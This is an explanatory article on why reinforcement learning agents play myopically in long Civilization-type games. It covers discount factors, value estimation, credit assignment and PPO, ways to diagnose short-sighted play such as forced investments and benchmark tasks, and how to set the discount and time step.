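# Short-sighted play by reinforcement learning agents in long games: causes, diagnosis and remedies

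## Rewards, values and horizons in long games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trying them out and receiving a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Researchers often study it in strategy games. In a long one, such as a game of the Civilization family, a decision on turn 10 may bring its benefit on turn 150. Agents often play such games short-sightedly, or myopically, collecting the points within reach and neglecting investments that would help them win later. In the usual example, from *CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the agent raised its score mainly by producing units when founding more cities would have served it better.

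In the *Introduction* to their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the features that most distinguish reinforcement learning. Civilization-type games are hard because the delays are so long and vary so much from one decision to the next.

### A Civilization-type game

Each player leads a civilization from its first settlers. Over hundreds of turns, the player founds and grows cities, researches technologies, builds units (movable pieces such as settlers, workers and soldiers), and negotiates with or fights the other players. Much of the research uses Freeciv, an open-source game modeled on Civilization, and CivRealm is a software layer that connects learning agents to it. *Terra Nova* (McInroe, 2025) describes a newer environment that imitates Civilization V and puts six players on one map.

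BIGAI's *Full-Game Characteristics*, a page of the CivRealm documentation, lists three ways to win: conquering all rivals, being the first to launch a spacecraft to Alpha Centauri, or, if neither happens before the turn limit, having the highest score. Terra Nova has four types of victory (science, domination, culture and diplomacy), and progress towards one often undermines another. Freeciv also shows a running score during play (the visible score). *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a sum of quantities such as citizens, technologies, wonders and culture, and uses "terminal score" only for its value at the end of the game. The agent should maximise the final outcome, which is the win, loss or terminal score.

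A turn is one round of the game and rarely matches a time step, which is one decision by the agent. The CivRealm agent first picks a category of action (a unit, a city, the government, or ending the turn) and then the particular action, so a single turn can contain many time steps.

McInroe gives three examples of how widely delays vary. A worker that improves a tile of land raises its yield at once. A building may bring its benefit after 20 turns, when construction ends. The benefit of choosing a good site for a city may take hundreds of turns to appear. All three decisions can come up in the same turn, and the agent has to learn the value of each from the same stream of rewards. BIGAI also points out that founding a city immediately brings more resources early on, but a player who explores first and then settles in a rich area may accumulate far more over the whole game.

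### A city or a unit

An example with invented numbers illustrates the conflict. On turn 0 the agent can either build a unit or found a city. The unit adds 3 points to the score immediately and nothing afterwards. The city immediately lowers the score by 2 points, then adds 0.2 points a turn for 100 turns, starting on turn 20. The initial loss is realistic, since Qi and colleagues observe that founding cities lowers the population, and with it the score, in the short term.

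Without discounting, the city is worth 100 × 0.2 − 2 = 18 points and the unit is worth 3. In the visible score, however, the city only recovers the 2 points on turn 29, draws level with the unit on turn 44 and leads from turn 45.

Whether the city is the better choice depends on the length of the game. If play stopped after turn 39, the city would have produced points twenty times and its total would be 2, one fewer than the unit's, so building the unit would be correct. An agent that prefers units near the end of a game, or when an enemy army is about to attack, may be playing well. Short-sighted play means choosing an earlier reward over a better final outcome, so calling a choice short-sighted requires knowing or estimating what the alternative would have led to.

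### From reward to return

At each time step *t* the agent receives a description of the situation, the state $s_t$, and picks an action $a_t$. The game moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward $r_t$. The agent's policy, π, is the rule by which it picks: for every state, a probability for each possible action. (In Civilization-type games the agent sees only what its own units and cities have discovered, so its "state" is really an observation, which designers often supplement with some memory of earlier ones.)

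In the example, the designer might set the reward equal to the change in score. Founding the city then brings a reward of −2, followed by nineteen turns with no reward and then a hundred rewards of 0.2.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1-t} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

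where *T* is the time step at which the game ends. A reward *k* steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its face value. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and both Murphy and the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, again by Sutton and Barto, use the word "myopic" for that case. With γ = 1 every reward counts in full. That is possible when the game has a fixed end, but with no end in sight the sum could grow without limit, which is one reason for having a discount at all.

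Murphy also interprets γ as making the agent behave as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. The interaction would then last about 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is called the discount horizon. For γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps. This is a rule of thumb, because rewards lose weight gradually, and a reward 100 steps away still has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one.

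### Value functions and their training targets

An agent that has to choose now cannot wait to see the return. It needs an estimate, and a value function supplies one. The state value is the return to expect from state *s* under policy π; the action value is the return to expect after taking action *a* in that state and following π from then on:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s] \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid a_t = a,\ s_t = s]$$

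The difference between them is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

With γ = 1 and only the rewards that follow from this one choice counted, the action values in the example are 18 for the city and 3 for the unit. If the current policy builds the unit nine times in ten, the state value is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.5, so the advantage is 13.5 for the city and −1.5 for the unit. An agent trained with these exact advantages would soon stop preferring units.

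The agent has to learn these values, though, and there are too many to list in a table. Qi and colleagues estimate that the number of possible states in the full game grows from about 10¹⁵ to 10⁶⁵⁰. A neural network therefore estimates the value, and training moves its output towards a target. The most direct target is the observed return $G_t$ from a game played to the end. This return is correct on average, but it sums many random rewards, so it varies greatly from game to game and the agent needs a great many games to get a stable average.

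The alternative is bootstrapping, in which the network's own estimate for the next state stands in for everything that happens later. The one-step bootstrapped target is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

This varies much less, and the agent can compute it right after each move, but errors in *V* pass into the target. With γ = 1, the correct target for founding the city is −2 + 20 = 18. If the network has not yet learned that a new city has value and outputs 0 for the next state, the target is −2. The unit's target is 3 in either case.

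Between these extremes lies the n-step return, which uses *n* observed rewards before the estimate takes over:

$$G_{t:t+n} = \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}) + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

With one time step per turn, the first 20 rewards after the city is founded include its cost but none of its income. The observed rewards alone put the city ahead of the unit only when *n* is at least 46. For smaller *n*, whether the city comes out ahead depends on the value estimate.

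One need not settle on a single *n*. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average over all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor λ (between 0 and 1) for each further step. They start from the one-step error, the gap between the bootstrapped target and the present estimate, and the average reduces to a short formula for the λ-weighted advantage:

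$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With λ = 0, only the one-step error remains, and with λ = 1, the estimate equals the whole observed return minus $V(s_t)$. Most work with this estimator, usually abbreviated GAE, uses a value in between.

### Agents that act on values and agents with a critic

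Q-learning is one of two common ways to turn value estimates into play. The network estimates the value of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random exploration. The training target for $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is $r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a)$, a one-step bootstrapped target that assumes the agent takes the best available action at the next step.

An actor-critic agent has a separate actor, which is a policy that outputs action probabilities, and critic, which is a value function. After a batch of play, training raises the probability of actions with a positive estimated advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the best-known algorithm of this type. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced its clipped objective, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from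 its previous value in one update. PPO usually estimates advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), and *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as doing so with a learned value function.

Murphy classifies Q-learning as "value-based" and PPO as "policy-based", but both depend on a learned value function, so in a broader sense both are value-based. The distinction therefore matters less for short-sighted play than the names suggest. A PPO agent doesn't use its critic to choose moves, but the critic's value estimates affect which moves training reinforces. If the critic undervalues young cities, the actor will learn to avoid them.

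Both usually take tensor input, so the game state reaches the network as arrays of numbers, not text. In CivRealm, single lists of numbers describe the player, sequences describe the units and cities, and image-like grids describe the map. A different type of network processes each of these, the results are combined, and a recurrent network adds a memory of earlier states. From this shared representation, one output selects actions and another estimates the value. Qi and colleagues trained the whole network with PPO. Terra Nova's observations have more than 100 input elements. A language model has been trained on text about Civilization, so before it plays it may already have some idea that founding cities early helps later, whereas a tensor-based agent that starts from scratch must learn what its input numbers mean from the rewards.

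### Short-term objectives and failed long-term ones

Agents can build a unit instead of a city on turn 0 for different reasons. One is a short-term objective. If γ is low enough, the unit has a higher discounted return than the city, so an agent that builds the unit has learned its task correctly, and more training would only reinforce that choice. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) defines myopic discount factors and policies by comparison with a Blackwell-optimal policy, which remains optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1.

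The rewards can also make the objective wrong, whatever the discount. McInroe warns that an agent might maximise its return in Terra Nova without meeting any of the victory conditions, because the standard reward is for playing well in general, such as by growing cities or building wonders, and not for progress towards a particular victory.

The other agent has a suitable long-term objective and fails at it. Return to the city with γ = 1, and suppose that the critic still outputs zero for every state. With λ = 0.95 the λ-weighted advantage of founding the city is

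$$-2 + 0.2\,(0.95^{20} + 0.95^{21} + \dots + 0.95^{119}) \approx -0.6$$

while the unit gets 3. Nothing in the objective favours the unit, and training reinforces it all the same. A correct critic would reverse this without any change to λ: the estimated value would rise as soon as the city stood, and the founding would receive its full advantage of 13.5 at that very step. Too little experience of mature cities can produce the same failure, since a critic cannot learn the worth of something the agent has hardly ever owned.

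Whether γ belongs to the objective or to the algorithm depends on what the designer wants. In the textbook account it is part of the objective. Schulman and colleagues instead take the undiscounted sum of rewards as the goal and treat γ, like λ, as a setting of the algorithm that reduces variance but adds some bias. They show that a γ below 1 biases the policy's training even when the value function is accurate, whereas a λ below 1 does so only where the value function is inaccurate. A better critic can therefore repair the damage in the calculation above, but it cannot help an agent whose discount factor gives the city's income almost no weight.

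## How to tell that an agent plays short-sightedly

An agent with a short-term objective can play the same moves as an agent that fails at a long-term objective, so watching a game is seldom enough to tell them apart. An experiment in CivRealm illustrates this difficulty. Its agent, which built units and neglected cities, is the standard example of short-sighted play.

### The CivRealm experiment

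Qi and colleagues ran the experiment as a baseline for their new platform. The result is now old, and some later work in CivRealm takes a different approach. For example, *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a team of language-model agents.

The tensor-based agent's network follows the design of AlphaStar, a program that reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II. It needs input of a fixed size, but the number of units and cities changes during play, so the software truncates lists that are too long and masks the empty places in those that are too short. A transformer, a type of network that relates each item in its input to all the others, combines the information about units, cities and the map. Once the actor has picked a category of action, a pointer network selects a unit or city from the list, and another output selects the order to give it.

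Qi and colleagues ran PPO training on eight games in parallel, making five passes over each batch of play. They multiplied the critic's error by only 0.001 in the training loss, so the critic may have had little influence on what the layers it shares with the actor learned. The size of that influence also depends on the scale of the rewards.

The first experiments used mini-games, which are short scenarios with their own victory conditions, such as moving a settler to a good site, winning a sea battle or trading technologies. For each scenario and difficulty level, agents trained from scratch for over 40,000 steps, with three random seeds. They succeeded about 90% of the time in a few of the development scenarios, including CityTileWonder, where the agent chooses which tiles a city works to finish a wonder sooner. Most scenarios were harder. The agents did better where rewards came at once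 and the task needed little planning, and struggled where rewards were rare and late. But the scenarios also differ in their maps, units and reward formulas, so the differences in success do not measure the effect of delay alone.

Qi and colleagues trained an agent on the full game for over 2 million steps and tracked the average score at the end of each game. The score rose, mainly because the agent produced more units. They called this strategy myopic because building more cities, though it lowers the score at first, would have led to exponential growth in technology and the economy.

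### How far the result goes

One possible explanation is how the score is calculated. It counts the units a player has built and killed, as well as things like population and technologies. If the reward followed the score, the agent gained some reward for every unit but lost some for every settler.

Each time step in CivRealm is a single action, so one turn can take many steps. In a sample log on the CivRealm package page, five different units move in five steps, all in turn 1, and the reward is 0 each time. Under one common set of rules, a player starts with five units (two settlers, two workers and an explorer), so giving each of them one order and ending the turn takes six steps. Qi and colleagues also describe a later position with 100 units and 50 cities, where giving each one order would take 150 steps.

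Each episode lasts 125 steps, which covers about 20 turns at six actions per turn and about 4 turns at thirty. In the late position, an episode would not cover a single turn.

The CivRealm paper gives no value for the discount factor, γ. I use 0.99 here, the default in PyTorch's PPO trainer, though the CivRealm agent may have used another value. For the earlier choice between a city and a unit worth 3 points, the table shows the discounted value of founding the city if the game continues after step 125.

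| Actions per turn | Turns in 125 steps | Discount horizon in turns (γ = 0.99) | Discounted value of the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 100 | 8.4 |
| 6 | about 20 | about 17 | −1.0 |
| 30 | about 4 | about 3 | −2.0 |

An agent that takes one action per turn gets a much higher discounted return from the city than from the unit. If each turn instead takes six actions, an agent that maximises its discounted return perfectly will never found the city, even though the game and γ are unchanged.

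The 125 steps could be the full length of each game. In that case the agent never experienced anything later, and no discount factor could have made a slow investment worthwhile. In a game of 20 turns, building units may even be the right strategy. Alternatively, 125 could be the number of steps that the program collected from each game before updating the network, a setting called "rollout length" in the PPO library nnx-ppo. The game would then continue after the update, and the critic's estimate at step 125 would be used in place of all later rewards. The wording "length of each episode" suggests the shorter game, but Qi and colleagues evaluate the agent by its score at the end of each game and fault it for missing exponential growth, which makes more sense if the games were long. The released code of the tensor agent would show whether the environment resets after 125 steps, whether the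 value at the cut is zero or the critic's estimate, and what γ is.

Other features of the set-up could have contributed. The agent received rewards only at the end of a turn, and Qi and colleagues warn that this may teach an agent to favour the action that ends the turn. To found a city, an agent must give orders to produce a settler, move it to a site and found the city, none of which brings an immediate reward. An agent that hurries to end its turns will give fewer of these orders. The agent may also have had too little training. At thirty actions a turn, 2 million steps amount to some 67,000 turns, or about 330 games of 200 turns, for an agent that starts out knowing nothing. In their slides on CivRealm, Qi and colleagues list "data-hungry" as a trait of this kind of agent.

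An ablation, which changes one component of a system and leaves the rest alone, could distinguish between these explanations. Qi and colleagues did not run one for the discount, the reward or the episode length, so their experiment gives much stronger evidence of what the agent did than of why it did it. They also did not continue play from the agent's own positions with more cities. Their judgement that cities would have been better is sound Civilization strategy and probably right, but it rests on knowledge of the game and not on a measurement.

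### Plotting the score against the outcome

Anyone who trains an agent can start checking for short-sighted play by logging the visible score every 25 turns or so, along with the final outcome, for a few hundred games. A short-sighted agent will tend to keep up with its rivals early and fall behind later.

The parts of the score often reveal more than the total. CivRealm records cities, population, settled area and units built separately, and Terra Nova's viewer plots statistics such as population for all six players over a whole game. If two agents have the same score on turn 50, but one has two cities and twenty units and the other has six cities and four units, their final results will probably be very different.

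Such plots can mislead in two ways. A rich starting position raises both the early score and the final outcome, so across many maps the two can correlate well even if the score is a poor guide to choosing between a city and a unit. Games that begin from the same position make a better comparison. Also, an agent that never owns more than two cities produces no data on how games with six turn out, so the sample should include games by other players, such as Freeciv's built-in AI players.

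The plot can show that chasing the score is a bad idea in this game, but not that the agent is chasing it, since the agent may neglect cities for some unrelated reason.

### Changing the horizon

If short-sightedness comes from the horizon, changing the horizon should change the behaviour. One way to test this is to retrain the agent with several values of the discount factor γ, keeping everything else fixed, and count, for example, the cities it has founded by turn 50. Each value needs several seeds, because runs of the same algorithm can differ a lot. If the number of cities rises with γ, the discount was at least part of the cause.

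A negative result is harder to interpret because a higher γ also makes the returns larger and noisier, so an agent may fail to learn at γ = 0.999 for reasons unrelated to its earlier preference for units. The designer can also use the table above to check for short-sightedness without any training, by taking an investment whose costs and income are roughly known, counting the time steps until the income arrives, and calculating the investment's discounted value. If this is lower than the value of the alternative, the designer has an explanation, and a larger network or a longer training run will not help.

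The other way is to change how much of the game remains without retraining the agent. In the running example, if turn 119 is the last, a city founded on turn 74 or earlier brings in more than a unit, and from turn 76 on the unit is better. A good player would therefore found cities until about turn 75 and then switch to units. If the last turn moves to 219, the switch should come a hundred turns later. An agent that builds units throughout the game under both limits does not take the time left into account.

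This only works if the agent's input includes the turn number and the limit, and if it has trained with different limits. Otherwise it cannot detect the change.

### Forcing the investment

The most direct test is to force the agent to invest and compare the results. The tester saves the game at a position where the agent chose a unit over a new city, then runs two sets of continuations to the end, each with many random seeds. In one set, the agent makes all its own choices. In the other, the tester overrides its choices until the city is built, then gives control back. If the games with the extra city end better for the agent, its own choice was short-sighted in the sense used here. The test needs a game that can restart from a saved position, and the software of Liu and colleagues makes this possible for Freeciv on a large scale.

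The number of games needed is easy to underestimate. If the agent wins 40% of its games after its own choice and 50% after the forced city, the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 200 games in each set.

If the agent does no better with the forced city, the city may have been a bad investment, or the agent may not know how to use it. An agent that has rarely owned a third city may leave it undefended or produce nothing useful there. To distinguish these explanations, a stronger player, such as one built into the game, can play out the rest of the game with and without the city. If the stronger player wins more often with the city and the agent does not, the investment was good and the agent lacks the skill to exploit it.

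We can use the same games to test the critic. In the running example with γ = 1, a good critic's estimate should be about 20 higher just after the city is founded than in the same position without the city. If the observed returns differ by 20 but the critic's estimates differ by only 1, the critic is wrong. Making this comparison at several moments, for instance just after the founding, ten turns later and once the city has grown, helps to find the cause, because an estimate that is wrong throughout has a different cause from one that is wrong only at the start.

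### Games designed to mislead

The best move in a full game is usually unknown, so it helps to test agents on small tasks where it is known. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) used four small arcade-style games whose rewards lead agents away from the best strategy. The agents saw only the screen pixels. Bontrager and colleagues trained five agents per game for 5 million frames with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a simpler relative of PPO, using the standard Atari settings and n-step returns with *n* = 5. They evaluated play 150 times in each game and watched recordings of it. For comparison, they ran six planning programs that had no training but could simulate the effects of their moves, and gave them 40 milliseconds to choose each move.

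DeceptiCoins offers two paths, and the agent can't turn back once it has chosen. The nearer path has a few coins right at its start, and the farther one has more. The game's three levels pose the same choice and differ only in the distance to the better reward, which grows with each level. On the smallest level, A2C scored 5.0, matching the best planners. On the second, it scored 3.79, compared with 4.0 for the best planner, and took several times longer to learn than on the first. On the third, it settled on the near path and scored 2.0, half the best planner's score.

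A score that peaks during training and then declines as the agent becomes more skilful is a warning sign of short-sighted play. In Flower, seeds are worth nothing when they appear but grow into flowers worth up to 10 points, so the best strategy is to wait. Early in training the agent was slow and clumsy, which gave the flowers time to grow, and its score rose. Then it found an efficient circuit through all the flower beds and picked everything too early, and its score dropped. It ended with an average of 229, while the best planner, a version of the A* search algorithm, averaged 605.

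Of the four, Invest is the most like founding a city. The agent collects a few coins and can hand them to one of three bankers, who takes the points, disappears, and later returns with more.

| Banker | Takes | Returns | Delay in ticks | Profit per tick | Discounted profit (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 0.06 | −1.0 |

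At first the agents bumped into all three bankers by accident and did fairly well. Training then taught them to avoid the immediate loss, and they gave up the blue banker, then the red one, and finally the green. Later they rediscovered the green banker and stayed with it. All five agents ended up with the same odd routine of investing with the green banker, running to a far corner, waiting there until the points arrived, and running back, though nothing about the corner matters. Bontrager and colleagues compare the habit to the "superstitions" that the psychologist B. F. Skinner observed in pigeons. They point out that the walk takes about as long as the banker's delay, so the agent's position could serve as a clock.

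The last two columns of the table are not from the study, but they help separate the possible causes. Suppose that γ was 0.99 and that the points entered the reward at face value. Then the blue banker was a bad deal under the discounted objective, and the agent was right to avoid it. The red banker was the best deal on either measure, so discounting doesn't explain why the agent neglected it. Most likely, the agent failed to connect a gain with a payment 60 ticks earlier.

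Even so, the agents averaged 69.6, which beat five of the six planners. None of those five scored above 18, but the sixth scored 190. The fourth game, WaferThinMints, punishes the agent for eating one mint too many. A2C had the lowest score there, −6.2, but its training had not converged, so we can conclude little from this score.

### Tests with an adjustable delay

The deceptive games mix several difficulties, and their levels don't vary the delay in a controlled way. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a benchmark whose tasks each isolate one difficulty and mostly come in a range of sizes. The tasks run on an ordinary processor in under half an hour, and evaluating one agent on the whole suite cost less than $6 at August 2019 cloud prices.

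The discounting chain task tests how the discount factor γ affects an agent's choices. The agent's first action selects one of five rewards, which arrive after 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 steps. Four are worth 1 point and one is worth 1.1, and which one carries the bonus varies between versions. At γ = 0.99, an agent that has learned its task perfectly will take the bonus if it comes after 3 or 10 steps, but will choose the quickest reward instead if the bonus comes after 30 or 100. To wait 100 steps for 10% more, it needs a γ above roughly 0.999. If an agent's preference flips at the delay that its discount factor predicts, the discount is the cause, but if it flips at a shorter delay, something else is wrong too.

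The umbrella length task tests credit assignment. The agent sees a forecast, decides at the first step whether to take an umbrella, and learns only at the end of the episode whether that was right. Nothing it does in between affects the result, and random rewards arrive along the way. Running the task at increasing lengths shows how long the delay can be before the algorithm fails to learn the right first decision.

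In the memory length test, the agent sees a signal of −1 or +1 at the first step and has to repeat it *N* steps later. Osband and colleagues tried values of *N* from 1 to 100, with 10,000 episodes each. A2C with a recurrent network did well up to 30 steps and played essentially at random beyond that, because they propagated errors back through the network over only 30 steps during training. DQN, which is Q-learning with a deep network, had no memory and failed at every length above 1. An agent in a Civilization-type game can have the same weakness. If training propagates errors back over only 30 steps, the agent's memory of a good city site that is no longer in view may not last until the end of the turn.

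Deep sea tests whether the agent ever finds a large reward that it can reach only by accepting small penalties. The agent moves down a grid of *N* rows, one row per step, going left or right each time. Each step right carries a penalty of 0.01/*N* and steps left carry none, but going right all the way earns 1 point. The penalties on that path total only 0.01, yet they steer the agent left. An agent that moves at random finds the reward on average once in $2^N$ episodes. In 10,000 episodes, that means about ten successes for *N* = 10, but only about a 1% chance of even one for *N* = 20. Osband and colleagues tested sizes from 10 to 50, and only Bootstrapped DQN, a variant designed for exploration, coped with the large grids. (Its name refers to statistical resampling, not to bootstrapping in the sense used here.) A higher γ or a different λ would not help an agent that has never reached the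 reward, because it has no success to learn from.

Test tasks with delayed rewards take little time to run, and a failure is informative, but a pass only shows that the agent can handle the delays tested. In a game with 30 actions a turn, a building that takes 20 turns to complete gives its reward after 600 steps. The delay tests in bsuite stop at 100 steps, so testing an agent for a long game requires extending them to the delays that occur in that game.

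### Five causes and their signs

The checks that take the least effort come first, starting with calculating the discounted value on paper, then reading the training logs, then forcing investments from saved positions, and only then retraining. Short-sighted play can have more than one cause. In the CivRealm experiment, for example, the score's treatment of units and settlers and the small time step both favour units.

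A wrong value estimate and a failure of credit assignment are the easiest causes to confuse, since both leave the critic's estimate too low when a city is founded. If the critic also undervalues cities that have been producing for fifty turns, its value estimates are wrong in general. If it undervalues only young cities, credit assignment has failed, because the critic has learned that mature cities are valuable but has not carried that value back to the decision to found them. Both diagnoses depend on the agent having owned enough mature cities during training, which should be checked first, because with hardly any the critic had almost nothing to learn from.

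| Cause | Sign that points to it |
|---|---|
| The discount removes the later reward | On paper, the investment loses to the alternative at the agent's γ and number of steps per turn, and wins at γ = 1. In small tasks, the agent stops waiting at the delay that γ predicts. |
| The reward penalises the investment | Games with the forced investment have better final outcomes but a lower total reward, even without discounting. |
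| The value estimate is wrong | After a forced investment, the critic's estimates stay far from the observed returns, even once the investment has begun to pay. |
| Credit does not reach the decision | The critic values mature investments correctly but barely reacts when the agent makes one. The agent learns the same task when the delay is shorter, or repeats irrelevant actions that happen to precede the reward. |
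| The agent has never seen the investment succeed | The training logs contain few or no mature investments. The agent begins to invest after training from positions that already include some, or after seeing other players' games. |

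## Setting the discount factor and the time step

A short calculation shows how low the discount factor has to be before an agent refuses a good investment. In the running example (2 points down and 0.2 points a turn from turn 20 to turn 119, against 3 points at once for the unit), a discount factor of γ per turn makes the city worth

$$V_{\text{city}}(\gamma) = -2 + 0.2\,\gamma^{20}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{100}}{1-\gamma}$$

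The factor $\gamma^{20}$ accounts for the wait until the income starts, and the fraction adds up the hundred payments.

| Discount factor | Value of the city | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | city |
| 0.99 per turn | 8.4 | city |
| 0.977 per turn | about 3 | a tie |
| 0.95 per turn | −0.6 | unit |
| 0.99 per action, ten actions a turn | −1.7 | unit |
| 0.99917 per action, ten actions a turn | 9.5 | city |

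At 0.95 per turn, the agent would turn the city down even if the alternative were to do nothing.

When γ applies to each action, as in the earlier calculation for CivRealm, a turn of *m* actions has a discount of $\gamma^m$. At ten actions per turn, 0.99 per action becomes about 0.904 per turn. A discount horizon of 120 turns is then 1,200 actions, so 1/(1 − γ) must equal 1,200, which gives γ ≈ 0.99917. Even then, the city's last payment counts for only 37% of its undiscounted value. Keeping it at 90% requires γ ≈ 0.99991.

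A simpler solution is to discount only the action that ends the turn and to use γ = 1 for all the others. The horizon then stays the same number of turns as the empire grows. With γ = 0.99 per action, it would shrink to less than one turn once a turn takes 150 actions. Discounting per action also penalises giving orders, since each order delays every later reward by one step. After fifty orders, rewards from the next turn on are worth only 61% of what they would have been had the agent ended its turn at once. An agent that expects positive rewards later can therefore gain by leaving its workers idle. Discounting per turn removes this incentive, but the game then needs a cap on actions per turn, because nothing else discourages endless orders. The λ of generalized advantage estimation is also applied at each time step, so a designer who changes how γ is applied should check λ too.

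### Why designers discount at all

The main argument against γ = 1, even in a game with a turn limit, is that it makes the return noisier. Suppose that the reward at each step of a 1,200-step game has an independent random part with variance 1. The variance of the return is then about 50 at γ = 0.99, about 520 at γ = 0.99917 and 1,200 at γ = 1, so the agent needs about 24 times as many games at γ = 1 as at γ = 0.99 to estimate its return equally well. The noise is usually worse in real games because the random parts are not independent. For example, a lost war lowers the income of every later turn. Bootstrapping reduces the noise, but with γ near 1 the critic's errors build up over more steps.

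Discounting can also help when data are scarce, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They keep two discount factors apart. One, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, belongs to the task and measures how good a policy really is. The other, γ, is a setting of the planner and may be lower. The planner estimates a model of the game from data and computes the policy that is best in that model under γ. The planning loss is the amount by which this policy falls short of the best possible one in the real game under $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, taken at the state where the shortfall is largest. With probability at least 1 − δ,

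$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward (none are negative), |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and *n* is the number of observed outcomes for each action in each state. $|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities, given the rewards and γ.

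The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead than the task requires, and it vanishes when γ equals $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ, partly because more policies become candidates. At γ = 0 the only candidate (barring ties) is the policy that takes the highest immediate reward everywhere. With γ close enough to 1, almost any policy could be optimal. A planner with many candidates and little data tends to pick a policy that fits chance features of its sample, much as an overly flexible statistical model does. A lower γ limits that flexibility, so it acts as a form of regularisation. Four times as much data halves the second term and leaves the first unchanged, so the best γ rises with the amount of data.

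The bound indicates which way to move γ but is too loose to give a value. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100 points, and at γ = 0.9 the first term alone is 90. In experiments on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, Jiang and colleagues found that the best γ averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.65, although $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ was 0.99, and that it rose as they added data. In those problems, however, every action leads at random to one of five states, so decisions have few lasting consequences and looking ahead helps little. A short horizon does far more harm in a game whose investments take 20 turns to produce any return.

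They also chose γ by cross-validation, planning with part of the data and evaluating the resulting policy, under $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, in a model built from the rest. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every amount of data. The equivalent for a game-playing agent is to train with several values of γ and compare final outcomes rather than discounted returns, which depend on the γ being tested.

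Experience from related tasks can substitute for data on the present one. In *POMRL* (2022), Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues extended the bound to a sequence of similar tasks and found that the agent could use a longer horizon as it saw more tasks. Both results concern planners with a table of estimated transition probabilities, which PPO does not have. For learned value functions, however, Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *AdaGamma* (2026), cite 2020 work by Ron Amit and colleagues showing that a lower γ has the same effect as an explicit regularisation term in several bootstrapping methods.

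### High discount factors in practice

*Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) provides the most relevant test for a PPO agent. A simulated robot has up to 2,000 steps per episode. In PointTSP, it must visit 15 zones as fast as possible. TimedTSP adds a deadline to each zone, and the episode ends if the robot misses a deadline. In ColourMatch, visiting a zone changes its colour, and the robot must make all six zones match. Rewards are frequent, so exploration is not the difficulty, and the true objective is the undiscounted return.

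Standard PPO nevertheless did better with discounting than without it on all three tasks, most clearly on TimedTSP. When Li and colleagues replayed a fixed policy from the same starting state, the variance of the undiscounted return rose steeply with episode length, while the variance of the discounted return stayed fairly low at γ = 0.99.

They then changed the critic to learn the variance of the return as well as the mean, and to update more cautiously where the predicted variance is high. With this change, PPO could learn at γ = 1. The table gives average undiscounted returns.

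| Agent | PointTSP | TimedTSP | ColourMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, γ = 0.99 | 23.48 | 14.15 | 16.45 |
| PPO with learned variance, γ = 1 | 23.36 | 16.19 | 16.33 |
| Agent that chooses zones, γ = 1 | 24.24 | 21.95 | 18.95 |

On one hard TimedTSP map, two zones were about to expire. The undiscounted agent went straight to them in every run. The discounted agent always went to the nearest zone first, and most of its runs soon ended in failure. Yet on TimedTSP it earned a higher discounted return, the quantity it was trained to maximize, than the undiscounted agent (1.12 versus 0.67). This makes it a clear case of an agent playing short-sightedly because its objective was short-term.

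The last row of the table shows the effect of a longer time step. One network picks the next zone, another steers the robot there, and only the steering network is trained with a discount. The network that picks zones makes far fewer decisions per episode, and its undiscounted training was stable. The designers chose zones as the unit of decision from their knowledge of the task. Methods that had to learn their own longer actions did no better than plain PPO. In a Civilization-type game, a designer could likewise offer "settle this site" as a single decision instead of a dozen separate moves.

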